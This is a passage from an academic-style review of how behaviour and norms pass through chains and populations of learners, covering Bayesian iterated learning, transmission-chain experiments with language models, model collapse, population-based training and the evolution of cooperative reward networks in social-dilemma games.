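Besides selection, several other departures from the model stop a chain of samplers from settling at the prior.

Having several teachers can affect whether learners drift towards the language their prior favours. *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents* (Smith, 2009) simulated learners whose observations could each come from a different member of the population. With 5% noise, a prior of 0.7 and three observations, the favoured language rose from half of the population to 98.6%. With a prior of 0.51, it still reached 97.8%. With a prior of 0.6, the favoured language took over only if more than about 45% of the population spoke it at the start, and otherwise its rival did.

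This happens because Smith's learners had to settle on one language even when their teachers disagreed. At 5% noise, two observations for a language and one against favour that language by 19 to 1, so the learners copy the majority even though nobody designed them to conform. Smith notes that the original result might return if learners understood that their teachers might speak different languages.

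The state of the world can also affect the outcome. Griffiths and Kalish assume that a hypothesis predicts what people do in a situation, but not which situations will arise. Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, drop this assumption, so learners can come to favour some hypotheses just from seeing which situations occur, before anyone has acted. They show that the chain approximately converges to the average posterior that learners would reach from the situations alone. For example, a norm about punishing cheats may seem more plausible to a newcomer who has already met many cheats.

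Perfors and Navarro tested the idea with chains of 20 people who learned made-up words for 36 squares of different sizes and shades. The final words grouped the squares mostly by size when the sizes fell into two clear clusters, and mostly by shade when the shades did. There were only two chains in each condition, but on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the languages scored about 0.7 for grouping by the clustered feature and less than 0.1 for grouping by the other.

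Chains also fail to converge to the prior when learners never abandon certain norms. If observations never mislead and the two norms never prescribe the same action, every learner identifies its predecessor's norm with certainty, and the chain keeps its first norm for ever. Griffiths and Kalish call such states sinks. When there is more than one sink, the chain's starting point determines which one it ends in. A channel that is reliable but imperfect can produce similar behaviour for a long time. With five observations per learner and 10% noise, a chain has a 91% chance of donating after ten generations if it began with a donor and a 21% chance if it began with a withholder. Anyone who stopped the experiment there would correctly conclude that the norm was being inherited rather faithfully, but might miss that both probabilities were moving towards 70%.

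Finally, the learners may not share a prior. Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2018), in *When Extremists Win*, point out that assuming a shared prior is often unreasonable. Suppose that half of the learners in the two-norm example have no preference and half give "donate" a prior of only 0.01. The average prior is 25.5%, but the chain settles at about 15%, because the learners with the strong prior mostly ignore the evidence, while those with no preference pass on whatever they see.

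### Does culture add anything beyond the prior?

Griffiths and Kalish concluded in their 2005 paper that iterated learning only brings out the learners' assumptions, and that those assumptions are the proper thing to study. Dowman and colleagues, who included Griffiths, disagreed. In earlier simulations with many kinds of learner, the size of the bottleneck had been crucial to which languages emerged, whereas for samplers it makes no difference to the eventual result. Bottleneck size mattered again in their chains of maximisers, and they argued that cultural transmission matters as much as the prior. Kirby says in his lecture course, *Simulating Language*, that the whole dispute depends on how a learner chooses once it has its posterior.

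The two camps agree that learners without any preference produce chains without any preference. They disagree about whether one can infer from the outcome how strong the learners' prior was. One can with samplers, but with maximisers, a norm that nearly everyone holds may rest on a strong prior or on one barely above one half. In Smith's larger model, the outcome did not even preserve the ranking in the prior, as some languages with high or middling priors ended up rarer than those with the lowest.

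Experiments with people support the claim that chains drift towards the prior better than they support either explanation of why. Xu, Dowman and Griffiths (2013), in *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, ran 30 chains of 13 people who learned invented colour words from a few examples and then labelled 330 colours. The experimenters decided who learned from whom, so selection played no part. Systems that began as random assignments of words to colours grew more like those used by speakers of 110 languages in non-industrial societies. This is strong evidence that shared perception and habits of learning can produce a shared outcome, but both samplers and maximisers could have produced these results.

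It isn't obvious which kind of learner an artificial agent resembles. Griffiths and Kalish mention that one can interpret gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, as a form of maximising. A language model usually draws each word at random according to its probability, which looks more like sampling. But drawing a word is very different from adopting a norm, and an agent may do something between maximising and sampling.

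### From languages to norms

Griffiths and Kalish end their 2007 paper by extending their conclusion to legends, religious concepts and social norms. The proof covers norms that meet its conditions, but cooperative norms fit several of those conditions poorly.

For a chain to drift towards its own prior, the learners need to share that prior and learn in the same way. Agents that run on one base model with similar prompts probably come close to this, and closer than people do, but a population built from several models does not.

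Learners also have to know how a norm turns into behaviour, including how often it produces misleading actions. This is hard in the donor game, where an agent with a good norm refuses to help cheats. Suppose that holders of "donate" refuse 30% of the time because they keep meeting cheats, while newcomers, who can't see the recipients' records, still assume that donors refuse only 10% of the time. In the two-norm example, the long-run share of "donate" then falls from 70% to 51%. The whole fall comes from newcomers mistaking punishment for greed, since the prior hasn't changed and nobody has earned more by withholding.

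Drift towards the prior also requires that each newcomer learn from one teacher and that success not affect who teaches. A group with a working norm violates both conditions, since many members show the newcomer what they expect and some punish mistakes. Smith's results suggest that such a group could keep its norm even when the prior favours something else. The anthropologist Thomas Morgan cautions that biases in learning can greatly weaken conformity's ability to maintain a tradition, and instead looks to the reinforcement of norms and the copying of successful people to explain how traditions last.

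The prior is best treated as an influence of unknown strength on cooperation among artificial agents, acting in every generation alongside payoffs and enforcement. Measuring its strength requires running chains of the agents themselves, ideally starting from opposite norms and with survivors chosen at random.

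## Do chains of language models drift towards their priors?

Chains of language models do drift, often within a few steps, and chains that start far apart usually end closer together. It is harder to show that they end at the model's prior. Language models are convenient subjects because an experimenter can run hundreds of chains and choose where each one starts. The experiments below involve no payoffs, and none of their chains handed down a norm of cooperation. The earliest experiments, from 2023 and 2024, used models that are now long out of date.

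### Using a chain to measure a prior

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) used the convergence proof to measure a model's prior by running chains and seeing where they ended. They told GPT-4 the age of a random man and asked it to predict his lifespan. A program then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and GPT-4 made its next prediction from that age.

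Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 steps. They estimated that the predictions settled after two steps for lifespans, three for cake baking times and 11 for films' box-office takings. The final predictions mostly resembled those from earlier chains of people, although they could only compare the graphs by eye.

As a stricter test, they asked GPT-4 new questions about how strongly a protein affects a gene and compared its answers with those of a Bayesian learner that used the prior from the chains. The correlation was 0.86 for proteins that switch the gene on and 0.79 for proteins that switch it off. A learner with no preferences scored 0.85 and 0.72, so the measured prior helped only a little.

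GPT-4 also did only half of what the theory's learners do in these chains. It formed the hypotheses, but the program generated the data from them using a known formula. The chains therefore didn't test how a model acts on a norm it has inherited.

Ren, Guo and colleagues, in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024), predict a different endpoint. They argue that a language model in effect picks the most probable hypothesis, so a chain ends at the one hypothesis with the highest prior. If the prior for "donate" is 0.7, Zhu and Griffiths's assumptions imply that 70% of chains end up donating, and Ren's imply that all of them do. (As the two-norm example showed, even learners who maximise need not end there.)

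In Ren's main experiment, a model saw which of five objects were present and whether a light came on. It then wrote one of 243 possible rules, classing each object as triggering the light, not triggering it, or undetermined. The next model saw only new examples produced from that rule. As the chain went on, the models became almost certain of a single rule. That alone is weak evidence of drift towards a prior, because a chain that copied its first rule perfectly would show the same certainty.

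A second version of the experiment is more convincing because Ren and colleagues changed the prior and the endpoint moved with it. They renamed one object "screen" and added a remark to the prompt about turning off the screen after the experiment. The remark was unrelated to the rule, but it made rules in which the screen did not trigger the light seem more plausible. They tried six strengths of this hint. When the original examples gave little information about the rule, the models ended up almost certain, at five of the six strengths, that the screen did not trigger the light. The hint had less effect when the examples gave more information.

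The same thing happened with a preference that nobody had planted, for acronyms that are ordinary words. Each model in a chain wrote 20 acronyms, using its predecessor's as examples. In chains that began with four ordinary words out of 20, the share of ordinary words rose to 94%.

### Where texts end up

Most other chains resemble the children's game of telephone, in which each player whispers a message to the next. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, had ChatGPT summarise a story and then summarise its own summary, for three steps and with five repetitions. They reused stories from experiments with people, and ChatGPT favoured the same kinds of content as people had. It kept warnings about threats at a rate about 52 percentage points higher than other statements. For details that fitted gender stereotypes,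 the rate was only about 6 points higher than for details that didn't.

Gossip survived better than other social information in the chains of language models, though it had not done so with people. This could help a norm that depends on reputations, but nobody has checked whether gossip about who helped whom also survives better. Most of the change happened in the first summary.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps with six models, three instructions and 20 starting texts, five times each. They were looking for attractors, meaning states that texts move towards from many different starting points. To find one, they scored every text for a property such as positivity and fitted a straight line:

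final score = I + s × initial score

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the chain moves the score closer and closer to the attractor's position, I/(1 − s). The attractor's strength is 1 − s. For example, if I = 0.4 and s = 0.2, a text that starts at 0 ends the chain at 0.4, and one that starts at 1 ends at 0.6. Further chains would move both towards 0.5.

Toxicity had the strongest attractors and fell to nearly zero. Texts drifted most when models had to continue the text they received, less when they took inspiration from it, and least when they rephrased it. A request to "write a strategy based on this one" therefore probably leaves more room for drift than a request to copy it. Results after one step were also a poor predictor of results after 50. In one comparison, Mistral 7B at first produced less toxic text than Llama 3 8B, but after nine steps Llama's texts were much less toxic.

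An attractor describes only where a given instruction takes a text, so it is not the same as a prior. A model that keeps summarising will produce short texts whatever it "believes". Perez and colleagues chose the concept partly to avoid assuming that language models have priors as people do. Their method uses a straight line, which can show only one attractor. With the two Llama 3 models, the positivity scores split into two clusters, which suggests that some chains had more than one.

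In a later experiment that makes the same point, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026, *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*) had models rephrase a sentence 50 times. When a model always chose the most probable next word, it soon repeated itself. Starting from "We begin with a prologue", Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "begin" and "start", while Llama-3.1-8B switched between a story that "commences" and a narrative that "begins". When the models drew words at random according to their probabilities, they kept producing new sentences for much longer. The test counted only exact repetition, so the meaning may have settled even when the wording hadn't. Mathematically, though, a chain need not have a single endpoint, since it may contain several separate sets of sentences that it cannot leave.

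In *Lost Before Translation*, the chain experiment closest to moral content, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. They asked each agent to share the important parts of a text with the next agent, and ran 100 chains of 100 steps. Of 26 details in a news article, 8.8 survived on average, and most of the others were lost in the first 20 steps. Names and places tended to survive, while percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt tended to disappear. Texts that began with different degrees of certainty or emotion converged on moderate confidence and a muted tone. Morally charged negative emotions faded especially strongly.

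This could matter for a norm that relies on punishment. A text that began with anger at a cheat might end as a calm remark that cooperation has advantages. However, the agents never had to act on the reports they passed on. The result also seems to conflict with ChatGPT's tendency in 2023 to keep negative content, but that experiment measured which events were kept, not how strongly the text expressed feelings about them.

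### Training each generation on the last one's text

In all these chains the model's weights stay fixed. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) had each generation learn by training instead. A model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original base model on them. That copy wrote the next 50,000 passages, and so on for ten generations. Because every copy started from the same weights, only the data passed from one generation to the next, as in Griffiths and Kalish's theory. The two base models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, date from 2023 and are small by current standards.

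The researchers repeated each chain with five random seeds, the numbers that set the chance events in a run. The difference between the runs' output distributions, on a measure where 0 means identical, fell from 0.042 to 0.019. Chains that started with ordinary text also became more similar to chains that started with artificial text whose grammar was perfectly regular. Their scores for compositionality (how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar structures) started at 0.41 and 0.52 and ended at 0.31 and 0.33.

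This is what convergence to a shared prior should look like, but nobody measured the prior separately, and the chains were still changing when the runs ended. Guo and colleagues estimate that the chains would have needed about 17 generations to converge by one method and 25 to 30 by another.

With ordinary text, compositionality rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then dropped to 0.31 by the tenth. An experimenter who stopped after three generations would have concluded that training on model-written text makes language more systematic. Compositionality also rose in the chains that began with regular text, though only from 0.52 to 0.54, so the tidying of irregular text can't fully explain the rise.

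Guo and colleagues also ran chains in which only 70% of the passages reached the next generation. These passages were chosen either at random or by a larger model, which checked whether a reader could answer questions from a passage, whether the passage contradicted itself and whether a summary preserved its content. The table gives the results for LLaMA-2-7B with ordinary starting text.

| | Start | Generation 10, no filter | Generation 10, random 70% | Generation 10, best 70% |
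| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compositionality | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Regular verb forms | 62% | 87% | 86% | 71% |

The random filter, a neutral control, discards as much text as the quality filter but made almost no difference, so the benefit came from which passages the quality filter kept. The result was nearly the same (0.47) when a judge from a different family of models chose the passages. Verbs still became more regular under the quality filter, but more slowly.

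Ren and colleagues found something similar without training. At the end of their chains, GPT-3.5's rules correctly predicted an average of 4.8 of the eight original examples. The average was 7.7 when an external program checked each rule against those examples and the model could revise it. In the acronym task, a filter that passed on only unusual acronyms kept the final share of ordinary words between 22% and 50%.

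A filter can therefore keep a chain from drifting where it otherwise would, but to protect a cooperative norm, it would have to favour cooperation.

### Model collapse

Model collapse is the gradual loss of quality and variety when models train on model-written text. Rare forms are lost first. In *Losing our Tail, Again*, Vanmassenhove (2025) gives the example of machine translation systems that too often translated "president" into French as the masculine *président*. Under repeated training, the feminine plural *présidentes* disappeared. In Guo and colleagues' unfiltered chains, the rarest quarter of grammatical constructions kept 32% of its original diversity, while the most common quarter kept 88%.

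Part of this loss is due to chance. If a form appears once per batch of training text on average, about 37% of batches won't contain it, and a model can't learn the form from those batches. Chance removes rare forms, including ones that the model's prior doesn't disfavor. A prior, by contrast, pushes every generation in the same direction.

Restarting each generation from the original base model makes the two easier to tell apart. A form that drops out of the text can return, because the next learner's original weights may still produce it. If each generation instead starts from the last one's weights, the loss is more likely to be permanent. Zhu and Griffiths avoided the problem by not training any models.

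Convergence to a prior need not destroy variety. If each learner samples its hypothesis, the chain would keep producing rare forms at the rate set by the prior. In Ren's account, the chain instead keeps only the most probable hypothesis and drops even those that were nearly as probable, which looks much more like collapse.

Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Amplification*, found evidence that drift can occur separately from collapse, the loss of variety in a model's output. When they repeatedly trained GPT-2 on its own output, its continuations of political sentences leaned further and further to the right. The drift continued even when they used methods that prevented collapse, and it involved different parts of the network. GPT-2 is a very old model, but if the two processes are also separate in newer models, a population could keep all its variety of expression while its values drifted.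 It could also lose an uncommon norm by chance, even though its prior favoured that norm.

### When a message is worse than none

*Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman, 2025) uses a mathematical model of Bayesian learners, not language models, to study the bottleneck. The learners estimate the probabilities of three outcomes, which are actually 70%, 20% and 10%. Each learner sees one outcome, updates its belief and sends that belief through a channel that carries a limited number of bits. The next learner uses what it receives as its prior. Unlike in Griffiths and Kalish's chains, every generation gets new evidence about the world, and the prior changes from one generation to the next.

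If the channel carried less than about 7 bits, later generations did worse than the first, which had no predecessor to learn from. With roughly 7.5 to 10 bits, performance typically dipped, recovered and then levelled off. Above 10 bits, knowledge accumulated almost as well as with perfect communication.

A poor channel does harm because the successor receives a safe default, here the belief that all three outcomes are about equally likely, and treats it as if it were based on evidence. The exact thresholds are specific to this task, and sensible learners might ignore such a message. But Ghafouri and Ferrara's texts had a similar flaw. After 100 steps, the texts conveyed fewer facts than the originals, yet human readers found them more credible. A written norm could likewise become vaguer while sounding just as authoritative.

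### Are language models Bayesian learners?

Language models come close to Bayesian updating in simple cases. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed models the results of biased coin flips. The models often started with skewed priors, but with enough flips they updated roughly as Bayes's rule requires. The remaining errors came mainly from the priors. The flips also influenced the models more than explicit statements about the coin's bias did. If the same holds for norms, a new agent may be influenced more by what other agents do than by statements in its instructions about what they do.

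It is less clear whether models then sample a hypothesis or pick the most likely one. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) revisits Zhu and Griffiths's coin-flip task to study this question and proposes a method for distinguishing the two. A model's successive predictions also may not fit together as a Bayesian's would. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) offers a procedure to stabilise them, which suggests that they are not already coherent.

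The theory is better at describing how models weigh simple evidence than at predicting where a long chain will end. The endpoint also depends on the model, at least for some traits. In the telephone game, texts grew shorter with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B but longer with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral. But when Guo and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, the two models followed almost the same path, with compositionality peaking at 0.47 and 0.48 in the third generation. Populations built on different models have diverged in the donor game, but selection also acted on those populations.

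Developers can change these endpoints through training. Perez and colleagues compared versions of Mixtral and Llama 3 from before and after they were trained to follow instructions. The later versions pulled texts more strongly away from toxicity and settled on shorter, more difficult texts. A new release could therefore change where a chain ends even if the starting text stays the same.

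## What does population-based training pass on?

In the chains of language models, each generation had to reconstruct what the last one did from a limited amount of text. Population-based training skips this step by copying weights directly, but habits can still disappear because each copy keeps learning.

### How the method works

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*. They wanted a better way to choose the settings that govern how a network learns. One of these is the learning rate, which determines how far each batch of experience moves the weights. Bad settings can ruin a training run, and the best ones often change as training goes on. One version of the method works like this:

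1. Start a population of networks with different random weights and settings, and train them all at once.
2. From time to time, score every network on the goal the developer cares about.
3. Overwrite each network in the bottom 20% with the weights and settings of a random network from the top 20%.
4. Multiply each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, and leave the weights alone.
5. Resume training.

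In the video-game experiments, populations had 10 to 80 agents, and each trained for one to ten million steps between chances to copy another. Ten rounds of copying can multiply a setting by about six or cut it to about a tenth, so the setting can follow a schedule that nobody planned. On 15 game levels, the method raised the best agent's average score from 93% to 106% of human performance.

Copying both weights and settings gave the best score on three of the four levels compared. On one of those three, agents scored 88 when the program copied both, 56 when it copied only weights, 44 when it copied only settings, and 77 when it copied nothing.

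### Learning between rounds of copying

In population-based training, reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's weights during its lifetime to earn more reward, and selection between lifetimes determines which agents' weights are passed on. In Price's equation, copying adds no transmission bias, since parent and copy behave alike at first. But the copy's behaviour changes as it learns, and that change counts towards the transmission term.

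In Griffiths and Kalish's chains, every newcomer starts afresh and applies the same prior. Under population-based training, no agent starts afresh after the first round, so initial tendencies enter only once, while the reward shapes behaviour in every generation. A habit that lowers an agent's reward will tend to fade even if every copy is perfect.

Luck also affects which habits spread. Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for two of their populations, and in both, all the final agents descended from a single initial agent. If that agent succeeded because of a good learning rate, its other habits would have spread too, so a convention shared by every agent in such a population may never have helped any of them.

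### Capture the flag

The best-known multi-agent use of the method is a system that learned to play capture the flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) described it in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, which *Science* published in 2019. Two teams of two tried to take each other's flags on maps that changed every game.

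A game involves thousands of actions and ends in one result, and agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing. So each of the 30 agents also had an internal reward function, a table of how much the agent valued each of 13 game events, such as picking up a flag. Reinforcement learning trained the agent to maximise this internal reward, while selection depended on its estimated chance of winning. A losing agent copied the better agent's weights, settings and reward table. Each inherited value then had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%.

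The rewards that agents assigned to game events changed over the generations. Early on, they assigned a large reward to picking up the opponents' flag. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent (which sends them back to base) and the penalty for conceding a capture doubled. Following a teammate became common midway through training and then mostly disappeared, although every copy had inherited the weights that produced it.

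The finished agents beat strong human players. Two professional game testers practised against one pair for twelve hours and still won only 25% of their games. The agents worked well together, but this doesn't show that selection can sustain cooperation in a social dilemma. Teammates win or lose together, so an agent gains nothing by letting its partner do the work if the team then loses.

### Evolving a concern for others

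Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) studied the harder case in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, using two games in which five players spend 1,000 steps collecting apples worth one point each.

- In **Cleanup**, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, and cleaning earns nothing.
- In **Harvest**, apples grow back faster where other apples remain nearby, and a patch that players have stripped bare never recovers.

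In both games a player can also pay one point to fine another player 50.

Wang and colleagues gave each agent a policy network, which chooses actions, and a much smaller reward network, which determines how the agent responds to other players' fortunes. The agent learns from the total reward

r = (own apples minus fines and their cost) + u(f), where u(f) = vᵀσ(Wᵀf + b)

Here f lists how well each of the five players has done recently. In the version that worked best, an apple's weight in f falls by 2.5% per step, so one eaten 27 steps ago counts half as much as one eaten now. The function σ turns negative numbers into zero. W, b and v are the reward network's weights, which determine whether an agent is rewarded, penalized or neither when others eat.

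Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy network constantly, while the reward network stays fixed as an agent learns and changes only through copying and small random alterations. Selection ignores u(f) and counts only apples, fines and the points an agent loses by fining others, so an agent gets no credit for the reward u(f) gives it when its neighbours do well.

The researchers compared several ways of forming groups of five from a population of 50 agents. Under random matching, they drew the players by chance. Under assortative matching, they grouped agents that had recently been about equally cooperative. In another arrangement, they matched players randomly but gave all five players in a game the same reward network.

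| Matching | Reward network | Total score in Cleanup | Total score in Harvest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | None | 0 | 400 |
| Random | One per agent | No better | Moderately better |
| Assortative | None | No better | No better |
| Assortative | One per agent | Very high | Very high |
| Random | Same for all five players | As high as with assortative matching | As high as with assortative matching |

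A score of 400 in Harvest is what a group gets by grabbing apples as fast as it can.

### Why selecting on individual scores failed

A simplified version of Cleanup shows the problem with random matching. Suppose an agent cleans because its reward network values other players' success. The agent gives up 10 apples, and the cleaning brings each of the five players 4 more. The group gains a net 10 apples, but the agent loses a net 6.

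- Under random matching, cleaners and non-cleaners meet the same mixture of players on average, so cleaners score 6 apples lower. The program overwrites them with copies of non-cleaners.
- Under assortative matching, a group of five cleaners gains 20 − 10 = 10 apples each, and a group of five non-cleaners gains nothing. Now the cleaners get copied.
- If all five players share a reward network and the program judges that network by the group's total, a network that makes everyone clean earns 50 apples and one that makes nobody clean earns none.

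The assortative and shared arrangements both work as selection between groups does, by making groups differ and tying success to the group's result.

Assortative matching had no effect without reward networks. An agent that is rewarded only for its own apples soon learns to stop cleaning, so there was probably little lasting cooperativeness for the matching to reward. *CoopEval* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier research that independent learners in one-off social dilemmas tend to end up defecting. A concern for others stored in the reward network only has to survive selection and keeps teaching the policy network to cooperate, whereas a cooperative habit stored in the policy network can also be lost through further learning.

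This may also explain why the shared arrangement kept working even though Wang and colleagues still selected policy networks on individual scores. That selection favours policies that leave the cleaning to others, but every policy keeps learning under a reward network that promotes the group's interests, which presumably restores the cleaning lost to selection.

The shared arrangement also has a practical advantage, because it doesn't need a reliable measure of how cooperative each agent is. Assortative matching does, and the researchers took theirs from the game's records. They used the number of steps an agent spent cleaning in Cleanup, and how far its score fell below the group's average in Harvest. By the Harvest measure, an agent that was merely bad at finding apples would have counted as cooperative.

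The two games led to different preferences. In Cleanup, agents only needed to value other players' rewards. In Harvest, the evolved networks had two large weights of opposite sign, perhaps because the agents also had to discourage others from taking too much. A designer might not have guessed this, which is an argument for evolving such preferences.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a shared reward network could stand for a cultural norm, which spreads when the groups that hold it do well. The analogy is loose, because members of a group with a norm expect certain behaviour of one another and can break the norm, whereas these agents could not refuse the preferences the program gave them. The evidence is also weaker than it looks from the curves, because the error bars show variation among agents in a population, and those agents copy one another. No control condition copied shared reward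 networks at random, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit came from selecting good networks and how much from sharing one.

### What later work on these games adds

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) measures how much of their reward agents must share for the group to do well. In a version of Harvest, all runs had reached their best performance by the time agents kept only 29% of their own reward. In Cleanup, one agent cleaned full-time, never picked an apple, and was rewarded only through its share of what the others picked. Selecting agents by how many apples they pick would remove this agent first, even though all the others depend on it.

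Wang and colleagues assumed that agents can see exactly how much reward the others receive, which is rarely true outside a simulation. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) drops this assumption and tests agents in both games. Other researchers still design the preferences by hand. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), a mixture of altruism and fairness made a group's earnings in Harvest rise slowly throughout training, ending at about the level the comparison methods had peaked at early on.

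Kinship can also lead agents to cooperate. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025), an agent's reward includes other agents' rewards, weighted by how similar their artificial genes are. In the donor game with c = 1 and b = 2, helping an agent that shares three of four genes is worth −1 + 0.75 × 2 = 0.5 to the donor, so helping is the better choice whatever the other agent does. Population-based training produces very close relatives, but an agent gains nothing from a relative's success unless someone includes that success in its reward.

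### Replacement without copying

In studies of how artificial agents develop languages, researchers have replaced some agents with newcomers that start with random weights rather than inherited ones. The newcomers must learn the existing convention by playing with the agents that remain, so researchers can see the effect of turnover without inherited weights.

In *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, Li and Bowling (2019) trained a speaker to describe one of 32 coloured shapes in two symbols, and a listener to pick it out from five candidates. Every 6,000 rounds, they replaced the listener with a new one, using 50 listeners in all. They kept the same speaker throughout and did not select agents for success. They measured structure, the extent to which similar objects had similar names, on a scale where 1 is a perfectly regular language. Structure rose to 0.59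 with replacement and fell to 0.51 without it. New listeners also learned the languages from the replacement runs faster. With 1,000 repetitions, the difference is reliable but not very large.

When Li and Bowling replaced ten listeners one at a time, structure stayed at about 0.56. When they replaced all ten at once, it rose to 0.59. They attribute the rise to the speaker trying new words when it suddenly stops being understood. With a single listener, success dropped after each replacement to 20%, the rate expected from guessing. With ten listeners replaced in turn, it dropped only to about 82%, so the speaker had little reason to change the existing convention, even where it was flawed.

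In *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission* (2019), Cogswell, Lu and colleagues trained five agents that asked about an object's colour, shape or style and five that answered, and regularly replaced one of each. With replacement, accuracy on attribute combinations not seen in training rose from 13% to 46% in the best configuration. Results did not differ consistently between replacing random agents, replacing the oldest and usually replacing the weakest. Random replacement does not select for performance, so the benefit came from turnover rather than from removing poor performers.

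The new agents learned from the others. In one example, a new agent used nearly the same words as an older one, and its answers led to the same mistakes about green circles, purple circles and red triangles.

Newer studies support the link between conventions and learning. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues trained populations of agents that both speak and listen. They found that languages with more widely shared conventions are easier to learn. In *GlossoGen* (2026), language-model agents invented a language over 14 rounds before a newcomer took over one of the roles. Newcomers did better when they could read more of the earlier conversation, but their results varied widely.

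In all these games both players have the same goal, so neither has a reason to break the convention. Turnover favoured whatever newcomers could learn quickly. In the donor game that may not be cooperation, because "never help" is easier to learn than a rule that distinguishes justified refusals from greedy ones.

### Populations of language models

Developers have only recently begun to apply population-based training to language models. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, trained eight copies of a small model at once on puzzles and on tasks that involve using software. Each learner trained by changing an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to an unchanged base model. The researchers made the copying more cautious than in 2017, because frequent copying makes the population too uniform. A learner takes over another's weights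 only if it has fallen behind by a set margin, after allowing for how much computing time each has used.

On the puzzles, eight independent learners that started with poor settings ended with an average accuracy of 41%. Copying alone raised this to 70%, and copying with altered settings raised it to 76%. The learners also became much more alike. Those that had scored best and worst in validation were 19 percentage points apart on the final test when trained independently, and one point apart when trained by copying with altered settings. In another experiment, new learners that received the population's final settings but not its weights did better than learners with the original settings but worse than the population itself, so the inherited weights carried something that the settings did not.

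Other recent methods alter the weights themselves. *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models* (2025) combines the weights of different models, adds random changes and keeps the best results, so a model can have more than one parent. Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026), in *PopuLoRA*, do something similar with adapters that act as teachers, which set problems, or students, which solve them. A single model that set its own problems settled on easy ones it could reliably solve, whereas the teachers in the population kept making theirs more complex.

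None of these methods selects for cooperation. Xu and colleagues' learners practise the same tasks separately, so none can earn reward at another's expense. If developers instead trained such learners in a shared environment, mixed them at random and kept those with the best individual scores, they would recreate the setup that produced no cooperation in Cleanup.

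## Can reinforcement-learning agents learn norms from one another?

Reinforcement-learning agents can learn from one another without copying weights. They can learn a route by watching another agent, and they can learn which actions their group punishes. It is much less clear whether a cooperative norm learned this way would survive as new agents replace old ones, because most experiments either give agents no incentive to break the norm or never replace them.

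The temptation to cheat matters because a skill, such as finding a short route, benefits whoever has it, whereas following a cooperative norm usually requires an agent to give something up. An agent that copies skills well might therefore still drop a norm as soon as cheating brings more reward.

### Copying an expert that leaves

In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) trained agents to navigate simulated 3D landscapes. Each landscape contained at least four coloured spheres, which the agent had to visit in a hidden order. The agent gained a point for each correct sphere and lost one for each wrong sphere. It could try to work out the order itself or follow an expert, a scripted bot that knew the order. With five spheres, a random guess at the order is right one time in twelve. The order and the positions changed every episode,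 so memorising one solution didn't help.

The agents received no reward for imitating, only for visiting spheres. They learned to imitate anyway, given the right ingredients:

- a memory that carries information from one moment to the next
- an expert to watch
- "expert dropout", meaning that the expert vanishes and reappears at random during training, so the agent has to remember what it saw
- an extra training signal for predicting where the expert is, which makes the agent pay attention to it
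- worlds that become harder as the agent improves

Agents scored zero if they lacked the memory, the expert or the attention signal. Those trained without an expert learned to avoid the spheres altogether, because wrong guesses lost them points. Without dropout, agents followed the expert but couldn't continue alone. The gradual increase in difficulty mattered mainly in complicated worlds.

To measure transmission, Bhoopchand and colleagues compared the agent's score in three situations: with the expert present throughout (A_full), with the expert present for the first half only (A_half), and alone (A_solo). If E is the expert's own score, then

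CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E

An agent that ignores the expert gets a CT of about 0. One that follows perfectly but remembers nothing gets ½ + ¼ = 0.75, and one that also remembers everything gets 1.

When agents trained in a small, fixed kind of world, CT rose to 0.75 and then approached 1, but later fell back towards 0 because the agents had learned to find the order by experiment and no longer needed the expert. CT did not fall like this in harder worlds. So agents that learn from their own reward may watch others only while the others know something that is hard to find out alone.

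The best agent also coped with worlds it hadn't seen in training, where the expert was a recording of a human player. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier version of the work, reports that the agent's CT was 0.85 in empty worlds with four spheres. An agent would get this score if, for example, it followed the expert perfectly and, once alone, earned points at 40% of the expert's rate. In a separate test of recall, the expert stayed for 900 steps and was then absent for nine more periods of the same length. The agent kept scoring well for several of these periods, although its training episodes had lasted only 1,800 steps.

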